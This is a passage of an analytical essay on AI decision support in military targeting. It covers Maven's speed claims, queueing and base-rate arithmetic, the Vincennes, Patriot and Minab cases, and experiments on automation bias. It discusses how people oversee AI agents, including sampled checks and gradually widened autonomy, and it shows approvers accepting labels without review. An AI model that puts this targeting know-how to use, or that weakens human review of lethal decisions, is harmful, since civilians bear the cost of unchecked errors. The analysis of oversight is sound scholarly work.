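| 1,000 decisions an hour | Targets chosen or dismissed | Army leaders, quoted by Probasco | Goal |
| More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Targets struck on the first day in Iran | Central Command, repeated by CSIS | Official count |
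| More than 2,000 targets in 96 hours | Targets identified with Maven and bombed | Defense officials, quoted by Terrill | Official count |
| From 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day | Targets "processed" or targets hit, depending on the account | Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, interviewed by Manson | Claim |

The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 is about labour. Probasco reports that the corps matched the performance of the 2003 cell, which many consider the most efficient in US military history. If the corps only matched it, the chain was no faster on this evidence. She doesn't define performance, since the details of an operational system are secret, and her team relied on interviews and a visit to one exercise. The exercises began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war. The count of 20 also excludes the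 engineers at 21 or more companies who built and kept adjusting the software. A hundredfold reduction probably overstates the saving, which could be far smaller and still be very large.

Army leaders hope to make 1,000 decisions an hour. According to Newman and colleagues, US forces flew 842 missions against time-sensitive and other dynamic targets in the whole 2003 invasion of Iraq. But the Army's goal includes dismissals, which can be quick. If 900 of the 1,000 cases are obvious mistakes, such as tractors, and each takes one second to reject, a single approver would have 27 seconds for each of the other 100, which is still very little time to decide whether to kill someone.

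The strike counts from Iran are the closest thing to hard data, but they measure throughput and are almost no help in measuring latency. A force that chooses when to attack can spend weeks preparing its target list, so it can strike 1,000 targets on the first day even if each decision took a month. The later numbers fit this reading. The official total was 1,000 targets on the first day and about 2,000 by the fourth, so the average for the three days after the first was roughly 330 a day. Tired crews or a shift to harder targets would produce the same pattern, and some of the targets were probably mobile ones the staff had to find on the day. Manson herself points out that the first day's total needn't be due to AI.

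CSIS calls that total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Hvylya likewise gives a starting point of under a hundred targets hit a day. That can't be right for the US military as a whole, because the air tasking cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets for each day's order, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. The lower figure may describe a single headquarters or only targets found at short notice, and without knowing which, we can't tell what has grown tenfold.

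Sources disagree about what the rise to 5,000 targets a day means. GZERO Media says the system could "process" that many, while Hvylya says American forces hit that many. CSIS cites one anonymous official for a fivefold increase in targeting speed. GZERO Media's wording seems the most accurate given the war in Iran, where Manson put the total after ten days at about 6,000 strikes, or 600 a day. If Maven could prepare 5,000 targets a day, only about an eighth of that number were struck, so something later in the chain was the limit. It might have been the approvers, the supply of aircraft and ammunition, or a shortage of targets worth hitting. The gap would be reassuring only if the limit was the approvers, because it would mean that people were rejecting many nominations or taking their time.

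### From cases per hour to seconds per case

The time available to review each case depends on the rate of cases and the number of approvers. The table shows the most time each case could get if the approvers worked without a pause.

| Cases arriving | One approver | Twenty approvers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 an hour | 120 seconds | 40 minutes |
| 80 an hour | 45 seconds | 15 minutes |
| 5,000 a day | 17 seconds | 5.8 minutes |
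| 1,000 an hour | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |

Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* also converts the Army's goal into one decision every 3.6 seconds. That is the pace of the whole headquarters, so one person would have 3.6 seconds per decision only if they made every decision alone. If the corps' cell of 20 divided the decisions evenly and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

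In practice, review times have to be shorter than the maximums in the table, because an approver working at those maximums is always busy and the queue keeps growing.

Speeding up the earlier steps can therefore make the whole chain slower. In the earlier queueing example, an approver who could review 60 cases an hour took two minutes per case when 30 arrived each hour and ten minutes when 54 did. Suppose better detection and quicker paperwork cause that rise in arrivals, and the software also cuts five minutes from the earlier steps. The delay then moves to the approval step, which takes eight minutes longer, and the whole chain is three minutes slower than it was without the software.

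There are two ways to bring the average latency back to two minutes. The approver can speed up to 84 cases an hour by cutting each review from 60 seconds to about 43. Or the commander can appoint a second approver and split the cases evenly between them, which lowers the average to 1.8 minutes without shortening reviews. A commander who looks only at latency will see about the same improvement either way. Speeding up requires no extra resources or permission, so I would expect it to happen by default on a busy shift.

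### Whether the saved time goes to review

Software could also give approvers more time. If Cukor's percentages are roughly right, an analyst on an eight-hour shift spent about 14 minutes analysing and the rest collecting. Halving the collection time would free almost four hours, enough to give every case 17 times as much analysis. CSIS similarly says Maven can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement, but it offers no measurement of either. The commander could instead have the analyst use those four hours to handle almost twice as many cases, with no more analysis of each than before.

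Time saved elsewhere in the chain is hard to turn into longer reviews by the approver. Suppose software saves three minutes before a case arrives, and the commander raises the time allowed for approval, including waiting, from two minutes to five. At 30 cases an hour, the formula then allows reviews of about 86 seconds, up from 60. About two and a half of the three saved minutes go to waiting, because longer reviews make a longer queue. Even if the software saved an hour, one approver with 30 cases an hour could not average more than two minutes on each.

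Saved labour is much more useful. If the software frees two qualified people from collecting data and they join the existing approver, each of the three receives ten cases an hour. Their reviews could then average 164 seconds within the same five minutes. An increase in approvers would therefore be the best evidence that saved time had gone to review, but the statistic the military favours measures staff reductions.

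Cukor's estimate can be applied to the comparison with 2003. If the 2,000 people spent 3 per cent of their time on analysis, they did as much of it as 60 people working full time. The new cell has only 20 people, so even if they did nothing but analysis, they would do a third as much for the same output. This calculation is crude, since Cukor wasn't describing that particular cell and the software now does some of what he would have called analysis. But anyone who cites both figures as good news should explain why this calculation is wrong.

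There is little direct evidence about where the time went. In November 2026, Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said an AI tool had cut a reporting process for the World Cup from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds and given officials more time to coordinate their response, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Supporters hope for this outcome, but the claim comes from the head of the team that built the tool, and the officials were handling incident reports, which didn't require anyone to approve a strike.

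Manson's reporting suggests the opposite. She describes an Army artillery targeter who distrusted the software at first, came to trust it, and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why it had flagged each target. He is only one person, though, and others may have checked the targets after him. She also says that the ability to verify targets is quietly eroding as the process speeds up, but the claim is weaker without figures to support it.

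She told Hendrix that to settle the matter, the military would have to disclose how long each decision takes and how many separate sources staff use to check each target. I would add the number of approvers on shift and the same figures for similar targets from before the software arrived.

Much of this information probably exists already, since Maven's supporters told Manson that the system tags every piece of data and lets investigators trace it afterwards.

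Exercises could supply some of this data without revealing anything about a war. The U.S. Army scheduled a division-sized mock battle for July 2026, as part of its Project Convergence experiments, to validate its new command network. The organisers of a mock battle know where every vehicle was, so they can compare the time from detection to fire order with the share of orders that went to the wrong place. They can also see whether the staff used the time saved by a faster network to do more checking or to fire more often.

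### Ukraine

The war in Ukraine was Maven's first big operational test. In early 2022 the US European Command set up a targeting cell with help from the 18th Airborne Corps. The software performed badly at first because its developers hadn't prepared it for Ukraine, snow or tanks. Staff gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, partly on images of the column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, as Manson told Bateman. During the corps' exercises, soldiers noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm less accurate, and they worked with the developers to improve it. Software that identifies a tank in a second may first need a night of retraining to work in a new place, and speed figures don't include that time.

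The cell passed its findings to the Ukrainians as "points of information", a term chosen to stay just short of the legal definition of a target. Manson says the Ukrainians sometimes acted on an American discovery within seconds, though these were presumably the fastest cases and she gives no average. The arrangement split the decision chain between two armies. The Americans could work quickly partly because they weren't approving strikes, while the Ukrainians who did approve them had to judge locations picked out by someone else's software. If they did so within seconds, they either already had a drone overhead or trusted the Americans without checking.

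Ukraine has its own decision-support system, Delta, which also combines intelligence from many sources. Its defence ministry measures success differently from Central Command. The ministry reports how long one case takes, which is 15 to 20 minutes or longer for the manual process, while the American figures from Iran are mostly strikes per day. Either country could be ahead on one measure and behind on the other, since a headquarters that strikes 1,000 targets in a day may still take hours to respond to a gun that has just opened fire.

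### Agents that prepare options unasked

In the Maven workflow that the Pentagon demonstrates, a person starts each case by selecting a detection. The newest tools can start by themselves. In June 2026 the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced a system of AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Edwards (2026) explains in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* that the agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders structured options within seconds. Testing and evaluation were still to come, so "within seconds" is the intended speed.

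Agents would remove the wait for somebody to ask a question, but they would also remove a limit on the approver's workload. An analyst can nominate only so many targets in a shift, which limits how many reach the approver even if nobody planned it. Agents that scan around the clock have no such limit, so the commander would have to set one, for example by capping the number of options per hour or letting through only those above a certain priority.

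The Pentagon describes the human role in two ways. Stanley promised to keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the department also spoke of keeping people in supervisory roles, and that predictive targeting will be one of the network's first uses. A supervisor is on the loop, but someone whose judgement is central to every decision must be in the loop and have time for each one.

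Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and carries out cyberattacks, is further along in using AI agents. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that a human was still in the loop for all of the agents' work and that people checked it daily. For each task, his staff consider whether the agents can do it alone or a person should still check it. They monitor the agents' performance, retrain them where necessary and gradually give them more autonomy.

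Dropping checks that rarely find an error is a sensible way to relieve a bottleneck, and it leaves people more time for difficult cases. But those checks also produce the record that justifies dropping them. A command could maintain the record by checking a sample. If agents complete 1,000 tasks a day with a 1 per cent error rate, and people check 50 of them at random, they will find an error about every other day. If the network changes and the error rate rises to 5 per cent, they will find two or three a day. They should notice the change within a few days, but until then the agents will make about 40 extra errors a day.

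## What is lost between the evidence and a machine's interpretation

People who check software's work usually see its conclusion and only part of the evidence behind it. In the wooded valley, a camera records a long dark shape under some trees. A few minutes later, an aircrew may have orders to destroy a missile launcher. People and machines convert the material three times between the image and the order, and leave some information out each time.

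### From an image to an order

Data are what a sensor or witness recorded. An interpretation is a claim about what the data mean, a recommendation is a proposal to act on that claim, and an order is an instruction to act.

| Stage | In the valley | What can drop out before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Data | An image taken at 06:10 through thin cloud | Its age, source and quality |
| Interpretation | "Missile launcher" | The chance that the label is wrong, and the next most likely label |
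| Recommendation | Strike with the nearest aircraft | The other options and the reasons for ranking them lower |
| Order | Coordinates, a weapon and a time | Nearly everything else |

Suppose the software gives the shape a score of 0.71 for a launcher, 0.24 for a logging truck and 0.05 for anything else. The display draws a box marked "launcher" around any vehicle that scores above 0.70 for a launcher. The approver sees the same box that a score of 0.99 would produce, and cannot tell that a slightly darker image would have produced no box at all. The display also omits the possibility of a logging truck, which would have given the approver a reason to look for logs.

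Some loss is unavoidable because a pilot can't study every image before take-off. It becomes a problem when the missing item would have changed the decision.

For a mobile target, the age of the data is often lost. If launchers stay in one place for four hours on average and may leave at any moment, the chance that one is still there is 78 per cent an hour after it was seen and 5 per cent after twelve hours. A map symbol without a time looks the same in both cases. The age of the data can also matter for a building, because people can change what they use it for.

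Losing track of the source can make weak evidence look strong. If staff copy one informant's report into three databases, a system that merges them may display three agreeing entries. An approver who believes the entries are independent will be far too confident in the report.

Language models add another layer of interpretation when they use another system's interpretations as data. CSIS reports that Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said such models can take in thousands of detections from image-recognition software and find patterns over time. They can also help analysts interpret what an enemy intends. If many of the "launchers" in the valley are logging trucks, the model may find a pattern that reflects a sawmill's working hours and describe it as preparations for an attack.

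People also lose information this way without software. The New York Times obtained the US military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in its air war in the Middle East since 2014. In one case, reviewers found that what had been taken for an "object" was a child, who died in the strike.

### Twenty launchers among 1,000 vehicles

Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the objects it flags if its targets are rare. Suppose software examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are launchers. It finds 90 per cent of the launchers, which is 18, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 980 vehicles, which is 49. It therefore flags 67 vehicles, of which only 18, or 27 per cent, are launchers.

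The calculation is easier to reuse in terms of odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (share of launchers flagged ÷ share of other vehicles flagged).

The odds that a vehicle is a launcher start at 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A flag multiplies them by 0.90/0.05, or 18, which raises them to 18 to 49, so a flagged vehicle is still probably not a launcher.

How much a second check adds depends on how independent it is of the first. In the table, a reviewer who looks properly is assumed to have the same error rates as the software and to make errors independently of it.

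| What the reviewer does with the 67 flags | Launchers approved | Other vehicles approved | Share that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the software's label every time | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Checks half of them, chosen at random, and repeats the label for the rest | 17.1 | 25.7 | 40% |
| Checks all of them independently | 16.2 | 2.5 | 87% |

A reviewer who only repeats the machine's label approves it and delays the decision, but corrects no mistakes. Checking half the cases gives much less than half the benefit, because the unchecked half still contains 24 or 25 mistakes. Checking every case also introduces errors, because the reviewer rejects about two real launchers.

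Human reviewers' errors are rarely fully independent of the software's. If a camouflage net makes a truck look like a launcher in the image, both the reviewer and the software may misidentify it. Automation bias can also make the reviewer more likely to accept the software's label. A radar return would be a better second check than another look at the same image.

The software can look excellent in a test. Suppose its developers test it on 500 launchers and 500 other vehicles, and it flags 450 of the launchers and 25 of the others. The developers could honestly report that 95 per cent of its flags are right, and a display might show that figure as "95 per cent confidence". In the valley, with the same error rates, 27 per cent of its flags are right.

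Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. The software labels 949 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, or about 95 per cent. A program that never flagged anything would find no launchers, yet its accuracy would be higher, at 98 per cent.

Reducing the false flags helps the approver more than finding the last few launchers. If the software found all 20 but still wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest, 29 per cent of its flags would be right. If it still found 18 but wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the rest, the share would rise to 65 per cent.

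### Published accuracy figures

Militaries publish very few accuracy figures. The best-known figures for Maven come from Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent.

These numbers are old for software that companies keep retraining. CSIS says Maven's performance has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but gives no newer accuracy figure. Matviyuk, a drone developer, told Air Force Times that camouflage is still a problem for automatic targeting in Ukraine, which captures less than half of the targets.

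A single percentage also leaves out how often the software flags the wrong thing. If 60 per cent is the share of launchers it finds, and it wrongly flags 5 per cent of other vehicles, about 20 per cent of its flags in the valley would be right. If it finds only 30 per cent of launchers, about 11 per cent of its flags would be right. With a false-flag rate of 1 per cent, those shares of correct flags would be 55 and 38 per cent, so an approver who knows only the published figure can't tell whether to trust a flag. The 90 per cent that Israeli officers reported for Lavender is a different measure, the share of marked names that a check found correct.

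Maven can still help with the search despite the gap between it and the analysts. If both figures are detection rates and the errors are independent, Maven or the analysts would detect 94 per cent of launchers, but both would detect only 50 per cent. A command that wants to find launchers would accept a detection from either, and one that wants to avoid killing lorry drivers would require both to agree before acting. A command could also search using detections from either and strike only with further evidence.

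### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had tracked the airliner correctly. The system's tapes, reviewed in the Navy investigation led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, showed an aircraft climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and transmitting a code of the type that civil aircraft use. Crew members in the ship's control room, however, had reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending and speeding up.

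An aircraft's transponder answers a radio query with a code. One operator on the Vincennes reported a military code that the crew associated with F-14s, but the tapes contained no such reply from the airliner. Fogarty's team thought the operator had probably left his equipment set to the distance of the airfield where the airliner had first appeared. A military aircraft on the ground there would then have answered the query, and the operator would have mistaken its code for the airliner's.

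The large screens in front of the captain, Will Rogers, showed the aircraft's position but not its altitude. Someone had to read the altitude from a small separate display and compare several readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Rogers had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, while his ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats.

The missing check was simply to compare two altitude readings. The airliner reached about 13,500 feet in seven minutes, climbing at an average of roughly 1,900 feet a minute, so readings 15 seconds apart would typically have differed by nearly 500 feet. Rogers heard that the aircraft was descending and did not get the readings that contradicted this. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers acknowledged him, but the suggestion didn't lead anyone to look again. The captain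 of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft not to be a threat.

Fogarty concluded that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role. The crew knew that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and they were already in combat. In terms of the launcher example, they started with much higher odds of an attack than the traffic over a busy airport justified, then interpreted ambiguous reports to fit that expectation.

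The computer aboard the Vincennes had the right altitude, but the crew needed it in a form they could use within four minutes. The case is therefore a poor example of a computer choosing the wrong target. Better automation might have helped, for instance by displaying the word "climbing" beside the track.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

The Patriot system made the opposite kind of error during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as the battery's own. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile.

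In the Tornado case, the display gave the crew an interpretation, a track marked as an incoming missile. The track was heading towards them and did not answer when they queried its transponder. A missile has no transponder, so the lack of a reply fitted the label, but it also fitted a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry thought the Tornado's transponder had probably failed without the aircrew knowing.

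According to the board, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. That is much longer than the ten seconds or less that Jacqueline Viteznik gives in her proposal for a minimum delay, possibly because the two figures start from different moments. The board found that the crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and that their training hadn't covered how to recognise false alarms. Waiting is hard for a crew who believe a missile is coming at them, but the board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if this crew had held their fire, because the aircraft was about to change course.

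Several possible checks were missing. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broader than the threat from Iraq required because they covered many types from around the world. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to rely on a radio relay through another battery and lacked the fullest available picture of the aircraft around them. With that picture, they might have noticed that the missile on their screen was actually a Tornado.

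The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. It criticised the identification equipment, the poor sharing of information between air defence units, and the system's largely automatic operation. Patriot's designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq it faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

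This is the launcher problem again, with a much lower base rate. There were about 4,500 friendly flights for every ballistic missile. If the system mistook just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Many flights also passed within range of several batteries, each of which could make the same mistake. A crew that trusted every missile label would do very well against the real missiles but would eventually kill a friendly pilot.

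A clearer display of their own data could have corrected the Vincennes crew's belief. The Patriot crew needed evidence from outside the system that had produced the "missile" symbol, so a clearer symbol would have made matters worse.

### The school at Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. The fullest account of how this happened is a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It reports that two American Tomahawk missiles hit the school and more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, counts three missiles. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

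The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. It opened a formal investigation in March after a preliminary assessment found it at fault, an unnamed US official told Michigan Public (2026). Officials say the investigation has been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior Pentagon officials wanted to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the work was still going on. Most of what outsiders know about the American findings therefore comes from people who spoke anonymously.

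The main published official finding comes from a non-binding report by the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, which concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure went beyond negligence. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another on the same day were war crimes, specifically indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

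#### How the school kept its military label

The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017, walls and entrances separated it from the base. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website and had been online for years (Reuters, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*).

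In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the main database the military uses to develop targets. The database therefore continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. That entry was an interpretation of older evidence, but once it was in the database, staff and software could treat it as a current fact.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises earlier reporting that the database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its entry.

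NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. But an image that old would be from about 2019, when the walls and the football pitch were already visible from space. Either the image was older than reported, or it showed them and the officials didn't recognise a school.

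#### Warnings and missing checks

The age of the data may have been visible to commanders. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen recalls that CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The alerts were built into the platform that staff use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

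Bloomberg's sources, by contrast, said that some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why they expected this. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in one system while other people were waiting for them in another. A commander could also have dismissed the warnings for a whole batch of targets before the staff who handled the Minab file saw any. Only the system logs or the unreleased report could settle this.

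In principle, far more time was available than on the Vincennes, because a school is a fixed target. The pressure came from the plan to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven* explains that staff had to reassess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets in days, work that would normally take weeks or months. Planners had a military reason to hit many sites at once, but it doesn't justify including a site whose file nobody had properly updated, since leaving out one doubtful building would hardly have reduced the surprise.

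At least two further checks were available. Target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, is optional under US procedures, and The Decoder reports that nobody has established whether Central Command used it here. The second check was a review by a civilian-harm team, which would have included mapping the civilian surroundings. No member of such a team reviewed the site, and Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts. The officials who described this to the Los Angeles Times couldn't say whether a review would have caught the mistake, though such a map should show a primary school.

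#### Whether software played a part

The school's wrong label came from the database, and people approved the target. None of these accounts describes software misreading an image of the school, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided on the attack by itself.

According to Bloomberg's sources, the site went into the Maven software with its old classification and later emerged among the targets recommended for the first day. In past wars, staff took hours to prepare such lists, and Maven cut much of that work to minutes. The sources don't make clear whether the software ranked the school highly or simply carried it along with the other entries. They say some personnel relied too much on the system. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for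 finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

In March, by contrast, officials told the New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to a common human mistake in wartime. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* likewise noted that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while the Minab compound was a fixed site it already knew about. The later sources were directly involved in the investigation, so their account probably deserves more weight, but no outsider can check it against the report.

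The two accounts are also compatible. Leaving a database entry out of date is a human failure, and so is assuming that a program will catch it. Software could have contributed by encouraging that assumption and by leaving less time for someone to question the entry. It is unknown whether the software changed the outcome. Without Maven, staff using the same database might have copied the same label onto the same list, but a slower process might also have given someone time to look up the address.

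The role of language models is even less certain. The Decoder says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but doesn't directly create targets. Neither report shows whether Claude processed the Minab entry.

The military has been slow to investigate further through its usual channels. Staff completed the first two stages of damage assessment within a week of the strike, and these indicated that the United States had hit the school. According to Cohen, by early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official said the separate investigation replaced it. Other sources said the two could have run at the same time, and that Central Command had restricted access to interviews that might have helped commanders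 who were still ordering strikes.

Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies or reasons to rule out a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. The function will be less useful if it compares the database only with records derived from that database, because those records can repeat the same errors. Some targeting experts suggest an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, which would add evidence from outside the military's files.

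Such a comparison would take little staff time for fixed targets. If it raised a query on 5 per cent of 1,000 sites, ten people could examine all 50 in five hours, at an hour each. But if CNN's sources are right, commanders had already bypassed one set of warnings. A new warning would need to hold the target back until a named person had looked at recent evidence and answered the query.

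## How people use automated advice under time pressure

When a target is held back until someone answers a query, that person may trust the software too much or too little. Trusting it too much is called automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, in which people reject automated advice in favour of their own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable.

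Accepting a wrong recommendation or rejecting a correct one can kill people. An approver who accepts the label "launcher" on a logging truck kills its driver, and one who rejects a correct label may let a launcher fire on a port. Automation bias leads approvers to reject a smaller share of wrong recommendations, and aversion to automated advice leads them to reject a larger share of correct ones.

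| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Correct use | Over-reliance |
| The person rejects it | Under-reliance | Correct rejection |

An experimenter has to know the correct answers and deliberately give some wrong advice to sort responses into this table. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions in tutoring, counts following an incorrect suggestion to a wrong decision as over-reliance, and ignoring a correct suggestion and getting the answer wrong as under-reliance. Many experimenters also ask for an answer before and after the advice to learn what the person would have said alone, since an analyst who answers "launcher" after getting that advice from a computer may have thought so already.

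People who spend less time on a decision generally make more errors, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. Automated advice changes that trade-off. Suppose an analyst working alone is right 70 per cent of the time after ten seconds and 95 per cent after a minute, and the software is right 90 per cent of the time. The analyst does better to follow the software if there are only ten seconds, but to check it if there is a minute. Relying more on advice under a short deadline is therefore not necessarily bias. It is a mistake if the software is less accurate than the analyst believes, and the deadline may also be a mistake if the target would still have been there later.

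### West Point cadets and the public

Concern about automation bias in military software dates back to at least 2004, when the engineer Mary Cummings reviewed the problem in time-critical decision support and warned that people tend not to look for contrary evidence once a computer has offered a solution. Experiments on soldiers came much later, and Kahn and colleagues say theirs provided the first direct experimental evidence of automation bias in a military population.

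In May 2025 the researchers tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They had invited all 529 students on a compulsory international relations course, offering a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course's points. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they played ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. They answered, received advice, and could then change their answer. The advice came from either "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst", which the screen described as either extensively tested and trained for the conditions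 or still in testing. The advice could be right or wrong, making eight conditions, and a ninth had no advice.

The researchers measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice. The public followed wrong AI advice in 143 of 1,592 rounds (9.0 per cent) and the cadets in 20 of 516 (3.9 per cent), but these totals include rounds with correct advice. For rounds with wrong advice only, the estimates are 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals (15.0 to 21.3 for the public and 4.4 to 12.1 for the cadets) don't overlap.

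The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 per cent). They changed their answers almost as often for an adviser described as a person (6.1 per cent) as for one described as a machine (6.5 per cent). Neither description made a significant difference to how often the public changed their answers.

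Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets better judges of advice, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. There is good reason to doubt it, because the cadets were also better at the task itself. In the five practice rounds, they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the public sample identified 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little reason to stick with a first answer. Adjusting for practice scores didn't remove the gap between the groups, but five rounds are a poor measure of skill.

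Knowledge of AI doesn't obviously explain the gap either, because participants' AI background didn't predict automation bias in the adjusted analysis. The groups also differed in nationality and took the test three years apart, and cadets were not randomly assigned to training.

The published figures may overstate algorithm aversion. Cadets reportedly rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, from which the researchers conclude that aversion is much more common than automation bias. But the totals of 516 rounds for cadets and 1,592 for the public are almost exactly what one would expect if they included every easier round with AI advice, even when the advice matched the participant's first answer. The researchers define following advice as switching to it. If they included those rounds, a cadet who was right and kept the same answer after the algorithm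 agreed would count as having rejected correct advice. Most of the apparent aversion may then come from participants who already agreed with the algorithm.

The advice was also right only about half the time, which is no better than guessing between two answers, so anyone who could do the task at all was better off ignoring it. Operational software is presumably right more often, and people may be less wary of it. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The cadets' low error rate may therefore not carry over to consistently accurate tools.

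The public sample comes from an earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn, who surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including urban residents of China and Russia. Automation bias varied with people's experience of AI in a pattern resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. A well-tested adviser persuaded more people to switch in the full sample, but not in its young and educated subset. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the survey is weak evidence about experts.

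### Two advisers and 30 seconds

A commander often has several sources of advice and learns only later whether a decision was good. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, built a naval game with both features. Each player commanded five aircraft for up to seven minutes. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend the player's carrier, and another recommended how many to send against the enemy's. The player had 30 seconds to decide while the fighting continued. The analysis covers 26 players, who played six games each.

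In Parakh and Feigh's study, players scored best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defensive adviser recommended sending them immediately, in a batch. The timing of the attack mattered less, yet after a bad game, players who kept the same defence often switched from attacking early to attacking late. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players struggled to work out which decision had hurt them and changed the wrong one.

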